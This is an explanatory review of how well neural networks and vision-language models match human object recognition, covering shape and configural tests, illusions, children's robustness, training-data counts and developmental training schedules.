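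Vision scientists have traditionally attributed contour integration to sideways connections in the brain's first visual area. The advantage for lines in feedforward models suggests that these connections aren't necessary, though the brain may still use them. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* reports that people detect relatively straight contours more easily than curved ones, and that feedforward networks can show the same pattern after further training on the task. It is unclear what would produce the pattern without that training.

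### The same pieces in a different order

Silhouettes and fragments both remove texture. Doshi and colleagues kept the texture and changed only the arrangement of image pieces, using visual anagrams. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

A diffusion model generated the pairs. At each step, the model estimated which noise to remove to make the picture look more like the first object. It then rearranged the squares, made a second estimate for the other object and put the squares back. Combining the two estimates gradually produced squares that showed the first object in their original order and the other object when rearranged.

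The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 pair in 81). A model that relies only on which pieces are present gives the same answer for both pictures, so it scores zero.

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP-type transformer | 75.0% | 77.8% |
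| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised transformer | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | CNN limited to small patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| BagNet-9 | CNN limited to smaller patches | 41.4% | 2.8% |

DINOv2 and CLIP-type transformers scored highest of the 86 models, and the best of them approached human scores. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 16.7%. The first and third models in the table have similar designs and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but one passes over three times as many pairs as the other.

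Training on restyled pictures, adversarial training and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* found a similar result on a test of three-dimensional shape. Networks trained on restyled pictures scored 68%, standard CNNs 70% and people 89%.

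Doshi and colleagues also studied how the successful models worked by restricting attention, the mechanism through which the patches of a picture exchange information in a transformer. When each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 could attend only to patches one or two steps away, the configural shape score dropped sharply. Letting it attend only to more distant patches made little difference. The inner puzzle pieces are about four and a half patches wide, so a patch limited to its nearest neighbors would mostly receive information from its own piece. Limiting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the low-scoring ViT-B/16.

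The team then compared the models' internal descriptions of different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring CLIP-type model, pictures made from the same pieces had similar descriptions. Past the midpoint, pictures of the same kind of object had more similar descriptions instead, and by the last layer sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered most in every layer.

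A model might solve the task without using global shape by relying on the new local features that rearranging the squares creates at the seams. This is unlikely for very small features, because BagNets, which are limited to features at most 33 pixels across, score near chance. Their scores don't rule out the use of medium-sized features, such as an elephant's trunk formed by two or three squares, without the rest of the animal.

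The anagrams look like paintings in black on a gray background. Some of the models trained only on ImageNet may have failed because of this style rather than the arrangement, much as CLIP struggled with drawings after training only on photographs. The reported scores are also consistent with a test of only 72 pairs, which would give DINOv2's score a standard error of about 6 points. This error is far too small to explain the gap between the best models and ResNet-50, but it makes the exact ranking uncertain.

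Across the models, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy pictures, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. It was also the better predictor of how much a model relied on the object rather than the background. These correlations don't show that using configural shape causes robustness, because the best models also had unusual training methods and large datasets.

### Shading and viewpoint

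A silhouette removes texture, but it also removes shading, which helps people see an object's three-dimensional form. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) therefore rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 directions and covered each with another object's texture. They made one version with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another, and a flat version in which only the outline showed the shape.

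When the task was to name the shape, shading raised the accuracy of 125 students from 87% to 92% and the average accuracy of five networks from 35% to 46%. The students were told to name the shape and the networks were not, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every answer that matched the texture had counted as correct, the networks would have averaged only about 61% on the flat pictures.

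In a second experiment, people scored 95% with or without shading when the object faced them or stood in profile. When the object faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading on the familiar front and profile views (12 points) than on the unfamiliar rear views (8 points). Cutler and colleagues concluded that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

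That may be right, but people had almost no room to improve on the familiar views. The networks had room to improve on both kinds of view, so their pattern of gains is more informative. Still, a larger gain on familiar views doesn't by itself show how the networks use shading.

The researchers also fine-tuned a vision transformer on shaded pictures of familiar views. It then recognized 97.2% of the flat pictures of objects facing away, well above the human score. But the test used the same 100 objects as the training, so the network may have learned those particular objects rather than a general way of recognizing shapes from behind. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, accuracy on shaded pictures still exceeded 90%. The transformer had evidently already extracted much of the relevant shape information but given it too little weight.

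### Controlled experiments and benchmark scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) use experiments like these as central evidence against the common claim that neural networks are the best available models of human vision. Researchers make this claim because networks recognize photographs accurately and predict human errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues argue that these scores don't show which features produce the predictions, since a network that follows texture could predict the responses of a brain that follows shape. They want researchers to change one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and check whether a model responds as people do. By that standard, they argue, networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision.

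The anagram results support their point about method. ImageNet accuracy did not predict the large difference in how much SigLIP and the ordinary vision transformer relied on spatial arrangement, and shape bias was only a moderate predictor.

Other vision scientists replied in commentaries on the article. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. In their view, a network can make a prediction for any image, unlike most psychological theories, and the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complained that the critics offered no better model and favored separate explanations for separate effects. DiCarlo's group preferred to add psychological experiments to shared benchmarks such as Brain-Score, so that every model is tested on every experiment.

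The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Lonnqvist and colleagues used Brain-Score's software to run a controlled experiment on over a thousand models, which meets much of what each side asks for. Controlled pictures can also be ambiguous, as the jagged silhouettes and the dots and lines show. A result from one or two networks can be mistaken for a result about all networks. In 2018, Baker and colleagues concluded that deep convolutional networks have no access to global shape, but they had tested only VGG-19 on the rearranged silhouettes.

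In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), who had worked together on the Tübingen distortion experiments, distinguished a network's value as a statistical tool from its value as a model of how people see. They argued that a good model has to do well in several respects, not only in predicting responses. They considered networks already highly valuable tools, but only promising, not yet adequate, models of how people recognize objects at a glance.

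## Vision-language models tested against people

Chat-type vision-language models have done well in some comparisons with people. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized rotated objects almost as well as people who had no time limit, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the average student on *LAION-C*. But other tests found that models of the same generation were poor at judging which of two lines was longer. This contrast comes partly from the models' vision and partly from how researchers question a chat model and score its reply.

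### Getting an answer out of a chat model

Unlike a classifier, a chat model replies in text, so researchers have to decide what counts as an answer. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on VIA-Bench, their set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and odd pictures. They scored every reply twice, once with a rule that looked for the chosen option in a set format and once with another language model as judge. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9% by the rule and 99.4% by the judge. Its published average over all six kinds of question, 69.2%, is the midpoint of its scores under the two methods, 64.8% and 73.7%.

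Refusals raise a similar problem. Athreya and Malladi left out replies that they couldn't convert into an answer, most of them refusals by commercial models' content filters. For the worst-affected model, this removed six of 80 pictures. If that model had named a hypothetical 70 of the other 74 correctly, it would score 94.6% without the missing replies and 87.5% if they counted as errors. Hou and colleagues counted missing replies as errors.

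A model may also get a question right without using the picture. When Hou and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-4 Turbo with no images, it scored 39.6%, compared with 29.1% for random guessing. It scored 88% on motion illusions, so the wording of those questions must have revealed most of the answers. Researchers often draw new test pictures because existing ones may be in a commercial model's private training data.

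Researchers know exactly what size of image a laboratory classifier receives, but a chat model may first resize a picture or cut it into tiles, which could matter a lot. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open models, but no people, on altered pictures from a general question-answering test. Strongly reducing the brightness lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild blur that looks like frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the picture or bending it slightly.

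Many chat models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked two Claude models to compare lines, discs and shades of gray that really differed by 10%. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered correctly in 77% of trials with reasoning at its lowest setting and in 100% at a higher setting. A researcher who had tested only the lowest setting would have reported a visual deficit. But reasoning doesn't always help, and telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to work step by step on VIA-Bench left its score at about 55%.

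### Covered objects and silhouettes

*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people online with the 16-category task. Circular masks left 7% to 100% of each photograph visible, and people saw the photograph for 200 ms before a backward mask. Several of the 24 models were more accurate than people on covered objects. Most of these models had trained on images paired with text, but one had trained on over 100 million images without text.

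The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Those trained on smaller sets of images without text often answered "clock" or "bottle", perhaps because the circles look like parts of those objects. Networks had also defaulted to "bottle" under heavy noise in 2018. Models trained on images and captions confused dogs with bears and trucks with cars, as people did. Still, the best two models matched human confusions only about half as well as people matched one another.

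The vision-language models that Tousi and colleagues tested are not chat models but CLIP-type models, which match images with text, further trained on ImageNet's categories. They received no text during the test, so language could only have helped by shaping what they learned earlier. The result fits Xu and colleagues' findings on caption-trained models, though in both studies those models had also been trained on far more images than most of the others.

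Athreya and Malladi showed 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including the chat models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and compared the answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. The people averaged 72%, and 34 models scored higher. Four of these, all commercial chat models, also reached the average human-to-human error consistency of 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency.

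The other 30 models fell short of the human level of error consistency, and Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and humanlike errors are separate properties. But a difference in accuracy limits error consistency here too. A model that names 90% of the silhouettes correctly can reach an error consistency of at most 0.44 with people, who average 72% correct, so some of the 30 may have missed the human level only because they were too accurate.

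### Comparing lines and shapes

Chat models' good results with silhouettes go back to at least 2024. That year Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests of the kind a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The tests used 1,586 images in all. The researchers took 29 tests from clinical and research batteries and generated the other 22 with software based on psychology experiments. They took human scores for 24 tests from published norms and collected the rest from 60 people online.

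Clinicians usually call a patient impaired on a test if the score is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. On the 50 tests for which this threshold could be calculated, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fell below it on 18 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. The models scored more than two standard deviations above the healthy adult average on only one or two tests.

The three models were good at naming objects, even from a bare outline of a banana or the silhouette of a bear, but bad at comparing the lengths of lines, judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place, and picking which of two unfamiliar blobs matched a third. They could name letters and simple shapes shown separately but did much worse when they overlapped. All three models scored below chance at matching partly hidden shapes, although covering an object had not stopped CLIP-type models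 from naming it.

University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* compares the pattern to visual form agnosia, a difficulty interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage. Patients usually have trouble recognizing objects too, and only a few case reports describe people who recognize real objects but can't identify geometric shapes. The researchers attribute the models' pattern to captions on the web, which name objects but seldom describe the exact length or position of a line.

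The number of deficits is less reliable than the overall pattern. Some of the tests had only five trials. If healthy adults averaged 98% on such a test with a standard deviation of 5 points (invented figures), a single mistake would give a model 80% and make it "impaired". The tests also used different tasks for different types of vision. Naming tasks mostly involved objects, while many of the tests of lines and shapes required comparing separate images. The models may have perceived each line well enough but been unable to compare two images.

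Other studies found similar failures in newer models. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on comparing two images, following a trail of clues across a picture and tracing a contour. The models barely beat chance on two versions of these tasks, which people find trivial. In early 2026, *BabyVision* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 on 388 basic visual problems, while adults scored 94.1. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* contrasts this result with scores above 90% on tests of expert knowledge.

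Tangtartharakul and Storrs thought that incremental updates to models trained in the same way were unlikely to remove the deficits. Newer models have improved on the 2024 result for comparing simple sizes. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the longer line, larger disc or lighter gray in at least 99% of Watanabe's trials, even with its reasoning at the lowest setting. The trials used new drawings rather than the clinical ones, and both items were in the same picture, so the test doesn't show whether the model can compare separate images equally well.

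Counting has improved as well. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) gave 33 models 12,855 questions of 13 kinds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted far more accurately than the other models when a picture contained many objects. GPT-6.1 Terra correctly answered 94% of questions about small details in large images. Neither Watanabe nor Kim and Moon tested people, so their results show that particular failures have gone but don't show whether the models now match human vision. The results on unfamiliar blobs and overlapping shapes come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

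### Finding a yellow square

Psychologists have long studied how people search a crowded display. A yellow square among blue squares seems to pop out, however many blue squares there are. Finding it among yellow circles and blue squares takes longer with each added item, because no single feature distinguishes it from all the others.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 1,250 people online and to three small models run without reasoning (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B). Each picture had 4 to 256 items, drawn flat or as solid objects in a three-dimensional scene. The people and models had to say whether it contained a plain yellow square or cube, and half of the pictures did. There were nine mixtures of other items, such as blue squares, yellow circles or textured yellow squares.

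The mixtures that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too. Across the 18 combinations of mixture and drawing type (flat or solid), human and model error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82. The models' error rates correlated even more strongly with people's response times, at 0.91. These correlations compare averages over many pictures, so, unlike error consistency, they can't show whether people and models failed on the same pictures.

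The averages also don't show which kind of error the models made, because a model that always answers "absent" is wrong half of the time, just like one that guesses. When looking for a plain yellow square among 255 textured ones, the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there, but they missed about half of the real ones. In the hardest three-dimensional scenes, they missed up to 79%. With yellow circles and blue squares, the models had the opposite bias. They missed no more than 9% of the targets, but in the most crowded displays they reported a target in over half of the pictures that had none.

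People handled missing targets differently. They generally took longer before answering "absent", and they were more often right when they did. Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the search harder for the models but easier for people, probably because people could ignore everything blue and check only the yellow items. The models had to answer in one pass, so a model that can reason or zoom in might do better. All three models tested were lightweight Google models from August 2025.

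### Cut and overlaid writing

People can read words that are partly covered or badly printed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested whether models can too. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joined halves of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", in two and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green.

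Ten people, all native readers of the script they saw, read everything correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other models read at most about 5% of the idioms. GPT-5 had the best English result, 20%. The models' success varied a lot between words. They never read "hardware" correctly, but they read "keyboard" correctly in 56% of attempts. People noticed no such difference between words.

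The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling, but the English instructions may have made it larger. They required the models to answer without any thinking, and the more detailed version also wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused together". The researchers suspect that models lack built-in knowledge of how characters and words break into parts, and that larger models alone may not fix this. The experiment can't establish that, because it didn't distinguish failing to see the letters from failing to work out the word. A person who is stuck can look at the red letters first and then the green ones, and a model allowed to reason or edit the image might do the same. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

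### Recognizing the object or the damage

In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) tested whether models can identify how an image has been distorted. This differs from recognizing what the image shows, since someone can recognize a dog in a blurred photograph without knowing what kind of blur it is. They applied 27 distortions to 100 photographs at five strengths each and asked 18 models to choose the right distortion and strength from four options. One of the wrong options was always the right distortion at the wrong strength.

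The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. Goyal and colleagues call this a major weakness, but the task was also hard for people. Three people with imaging experience judged 256 of the pictures and averaged 60.2% individually, slightly below the best model. Their majority answer scored 65.7%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. GPT-5.4 was right on 38% of the mildest distortions and 73% of the strongest, so it did worst on the distortions that would interfere least with recognizing an object. A low score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't recognize distorted objects.

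Predicting the effect of damage is a separate ability, and asking a model where its vision is weak can't replace testing it. Kim and Moon asked models how much their accuracy would fall as pictures became more blurred, noisy, compressed or covered. Most open models overestimated how much blur would reduce their accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses much better, but assuming that they would lose as much as other models did would have been at least as accurate. GPT-6.1 Terra also predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in large images, but it scored 94% on that task.

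### What counts as right in an illusion

People scored 93.3% on VIA-Bench, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best of more than 20 models, scored 69.2%. The gap was widest for pictures that break a familiar rule, such as a hand with six fingers. People got 87% of those right and Gemini 3 Pro about 44%, probably because models tend to give the answer that is usually true.

A higher score on VIA-Bench's true illusions doesn't mean more humanlike vision, because the benchmark counts the physically correct answer as right. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. A model that doesn't see the illusion could therefore score higher than one that sees as people do.

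Watanabe asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 two kinds of question about 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it in 3% of trials with reasoning and 13% without. These results supersede earlier reports that models give the illusory answer when asked for the facts, at least for these illusions. When told that the lines were equal and asked which *looked* longer, the models gave the illusory answer in 71 to 89% of trials.

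Those answers could come from the picture or from having read about famous illusions. To tell these apart, Watanabe also drew each illusion in reverse, so that the other line should look longer. When Sonnet with reasoning picked a side, it chose the one predicted by the illusion 85% of the time, which a fixed preference for "top" or "left" can't explain.

For other figures, the models were answering from memory. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the illusion, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

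## Children, experience and the amount of training data

If people are robust because they have seen so much, as seems largely true of the most robust models, young children should be much worse than adults at recognizing distorted images.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, and nine adults. They turned the 16-category task into a game in which each child chose a character, such as a spy or a safari guide, who needed practice at identifying objects. Each picture appeared for 300 ms, rather than the usual 200 ms, and was followed by a mask. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a laminated sheet, with no time limit, and the experimenter clicked the chosen answer. After every 20 pictures, the child collected coins and stars and could stop or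 carry on.

One group of 48 children saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels. Another group of 46 saw eidolons at four strengths, and a third group of 52 saw cue-conflict pictures. Three adults took each version of the test.

Two features of the design favor the children a little. The experimenters used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier studies, which gives people of any age an advantage over the models. Children could also stop early, so those who were enjoying themselves contributed more answers. The fifteen 4- to 6-year-olds in the noise experiment averaged about 80 trials each, while every adult did 320.

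### Small adults

Accuracy rose with age, mostly between the 4- to 6-year-olds and the 7- to 9-year-olds. But the youngest children were less accurate even on undistorted pictures. Relative to that baseline, noise lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered adults' accuracy, and eidolon distortions affected them only slightly more than adults.

The youngest children's errors were concentrated in certain categories. They recognized 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes and cars. This suggests that they had more left to learn about clocks than about seeing through noise. A relative measure makes weak observers look more robust than they are, since the accuracy of someone who guesses at random doesn't fall when the image is distorted, so Huber and colleagues also reported absolute accuracy.

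They compared the children with five CNNs. Four were among the most robust of their kind for the size of their training sets, and the fifth, VGG-19, was an older standard model.

| Model | Images in training set | Images shown during training, counting repeats | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 95 and 115 million | 15 to 30% below 4- to 6-year-olds |
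| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | Similar to 6- to 7-year-olds |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | Similar to BiT-M |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | Similar to 13- to 15-year-olds |

Children's strategies also looked similar to those of adults. The 4- to 6-year-olds had a shape bias of 88% and the adults 97%, while no model exceeded 57%. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between models and people.

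Some of that gap comes from accuracy, because VGG-19 recognizes so little under noise that its kappa with anyone must be low. But children and adults also differed in accuracy, and they still agreed with each other. The five models barely agreed with one another (0.18 at most), although standard CNNs had agreed closely in earlier studies. Some pairs of observers had only 20 pictures in common, so the averages are much more reliable than any single value.

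Even younger children can do a harder version of the task. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed 3- to 5-year-olds sparse outlines of objects for 100 to 300 ms, with masks before and after. The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, found that 3-year-olds succeeded even at 100 ms. According to Temple University (2025), the only models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than any person could get.

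Children don't resemble adults on every test, however. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* used two-tone images, which reduce a photograph to patches of black and white. When asked to find a hat in one of these images, many 4- and 5-year-olds chose a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. They seemed to match local outlines, roughly as critics say CNNs do, instead of grouping the patches into a whole object.

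### How many images has a child seen?

Huber and colleagues based their estimate on fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot and take in most of their information. A 5-year-old has been awake for about 99.4 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations per second when looking at pictures. That gives

99.4 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations.

But a child who spends an hour in the kitchen makes about 9,200 fixations, all in the same kitchen. The researchers therefore also divided the total number of fixations by 3, 24 and 60, describing these as a new image about every second, every eight seconds and every minute. Dividing by 60 gives an image every 23 seconds, or 4.2 million by age 5. The last row below uses waking minutes instead.

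| What counts as one image | Age 5 | Age 14 | Age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254 million | 779 million | 2,024 million |
| About one per second | 85 million | 259 million | 675 million |
| About one every eight seconds | 11 million | 32 million | 84 million |
| One per minute | 1.7 million | 4.5 million | 9.9 million |

The same problem arises for models, because training shows them each image many times, usually cropped or altered differently. SWAG needed about nine times as much data as a 14-year-old if one compares its 7.2 billion image presentations with the child's fixations. It needed about 110 times as much if one compares its 3.6 billion distinct images with the child's total at one new image every eight seconds.

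Huber and colleagues concluded that people use data more efficiently whichever way one counts, but the comparison with BiT-M is less clear. Interpolating between their age groups gives about 320 million fixations for a child of six and a half, not far below BiT-M's 420 million presentations. At one image every eight seconds, the same child has seen about 13.5 million images, close to the 14 million in BiT-M's training set. The gap is larger on the other two counts. At one image per second, BiT-M's presentations outnumber the child's images by about four to one, and at one per waking minute, its training set outnumbers them by nearly seven to one.

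These counts also don't measure variety. Toddlers see a few objects over and over, from many angles and in changing light, whereas a web collection has millions of objects that mostly appear once. It isn't obvious which is better for learning to recognize a chair. But the estimate makes it implausible that a 5-year-old's robustness comes from billions of different images, as SWAG's does.

### From a billion years to fourteen

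Another approach is to give models the kind of input that people get. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) trained networks without labels on 1,301 hours of video, about half from head-mounted cameras and half from films. The networks then received 13 labeled pictures of each ImageNet category, as two human annotators had in an earlier study. The networks' top five guesses included the right answer for about 43% of pictures, compared with at least 90% for people.

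Orhan repeated the training with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video and extrapolated the trend linearly against the logarithm of viewing time. To match people, one learning method would need an estimated 0.9 million years of video and the other 1.4 billion years. For the 17 image sets in the 2021 robustness benchmark, the estimates were 33 million years and over a trillion years.

Small differences in how fast accuracy improves with more video greatly change these estimates. The networks were about 47 points short of human accuracy. The million-year estimate implies a gain of about 7 points for every tenfold increase in video, and the billion-year estimate implies about 4.6, so a difference of 2.4 points changes the estimate more than a thousandfold. Doubling the number of labeled pictures also cut the ImageNet estimates by a factor of over a hundred, but it made little difference to the estimates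 for distorted pictures.

Two years later Orhan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The 2021 study had increased only the amount of video, using fairly small networks and low-resolution images. For *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) trained 78 vision transformers on up to 4,971 hours of video, varying network size and image resolution too, and fitted the formula

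accuracy = (α₁ log *n* + β₁)(α₂ log *d* + β₂)(α₃ log *r* + β₃),

where *n* is the amount of video, *d* the number of parameters and *r* the number of pixels. Because the three terms multiply, increasing them together helps much more than increasing one alone.

According to the formula, a network with 15.8 billion parameters, trained on 14.2 years of video and using images of 2,380 × 2,380 pixels, would score 70.6% on the robustness benchmark, close to the human 72.3%. The largest network Orhan trained scored 39.0%. The projection goes 25 times beyond the data in all three quantities at once. It also assumes extra training on 2% of ImageNet's labeled pictures, and without that training the projected score drops to 45.0%.

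The 14.2 years include no time for sleep. By Huber and colleagues' figures for waking time, a person reaches that total at about 22, long after becoming robust to noise, so even the optimistic projection leaves the model less efficient than a child. However, the second study shows that the million-year estimates were so high partly because the networks were small.

### Video from infants' heads

Since 2020, researchers have also trained models on recordings from cameras that infants wear. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. The newer BabyView collection has 868 hours from 34 children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a CLIP-type model that learned to link words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings. The paper adds that the robustness of such learning is still in question.

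Standard self-supervised methods do much worse on infant video than on ImageNet. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) suggest that shaky cameras, hidden objects and a narrow range of surroundings may explain this. They gave their model a different task, which is to predict the rest of a video frame from 10% of its patches and a full frame recorded up to 450 ms earlier. The full frame shows what the objects look like, so the few patches mainly provide information about movement.

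Once the model is trained, the researchers can find an object by shifting one patch of it and checking which other parts of the picture the model predicts will move. Trained only on BabyView, the model rivaled several systems trained on labeled data at tracking motion and outlining objects. It identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

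This is the best evidence so far that a change of method can make up for a lack of data. But the model doesn't name objects, and nobody has shown that it would recognize a dog through heavy noise. It was also compared with other systems, not with children.

### Starting with poor eyesight

Infants' early vision is blurry, weak in color and insensitive to faint contrast. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations (2025)* summarizes a hypothesis that these limits are useful because a brain that receives no fine detail has to combine information over larger areas, and so learns the overall form of objects.

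Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, built a training schedule on this idea. They collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match each age. Blur imitates poor acuity, and mixing each picture with a gray copy imitates weak color vision. For contrast, they split the image into waves of different widths and delete those with power below

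*T* = *P* β (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/λ, 1),

where *P* is the power of the strongest wave, *C* is contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at an age of *t* months, and β and λ are adjustable settings. With β at 0.0001, for example, a newborn's version of a photograph loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest. Both the deleted detail and the color return as training goes on.

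An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A fast version of the schedule raised its shape bias to 0.70 and its accuracy to 65.0%. A slower version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the slowest reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the level of a young child. The schedule also raised shape bias in eight other networks, including two vision transformers.

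Contrast mattered most, which was unexpected because earlier work had concentrated on blur. Networks trained with only the contrast schedule reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together, though each network in the contrast and blur comparison was trained only once. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was markedly lower than with the natural order, so the benefit doesn't come only from a greater variety of training images.

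They then tested the slower version on 16 kinds of degradation. When the degradation was strong, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as heavy compression. They compared it with humans only on blurred pictures, where its accuracy roughly followed that of 20 people.

The slowest version was also better at spotting shapes hidden in scenes, such as a bird formed by the buildings of a village. It named the shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 9% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 17% for the best vision transformer and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The chat models' scores are hard to interpret, because they were told to answer with one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and weren't told about a hidden shape.

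Lu and colleagues say their model relies on shape more than any previously reported. That overlooks the image generator Imagen, which had reached a shape bias of 99% in 2023. Blurring the test images later raised CLIP's shape bias to 96% without further training. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that the cue-conflict test is unreliable in how it constructs the two cues and how it scores them. Results on the hidden shapes and degraded photographs are therefore better evidence for the training schedule than the model's shape bias is.

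*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is close to an independent replication. Its networks learned without labels from videos of objects, and during the first 30% of training the videos went from gray to color and from blurry to sharp. The networks also learned to treat neighboring frames as views of the same thing. They did better than standard self-supervised networks on clean and corrupted pictures, including when they trained on SAYCam. The study didn't simulate contrast sensitivity, so it supports the general idea but not the claim that contrast matters most.

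The schedule makes better use of a given dataset, but it doesn't bring training down to a child's scale. Lu and colleagues' networks went through their 1.5 million labeled photographs 300 times, or 450 million presentations, which is more than the number of fixations a 5-year-old has made. A smaller set of 280,000 photographs gave similar results with 84 million presentations, about as many images as a 5-year-old has seen at one per second, though few children get a label with each image.

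### What else children might have

Children also choose what to look at. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, tracked toddlers' eyes during play and trained a model on the part of each video frame where the child was looking. The toddlers' gaze patterns helped the model recognize objects from different viewpoints. Touch may help too. Huber and colleagues cite a simulation in which networks that learned from both touch and vision handled changes of viewpoint better. Neither experiment involved noise or blur, so it is a guess that these advantages extend to distorted images.

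Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may create their own training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams. If so, counting only what reaches a child's eyes underestimates how much data the child learns from. The recombined memories would be somewhat like the altered copies of photographs that engineers already use to train models. At least one model became more robust with a simulated dream phase.

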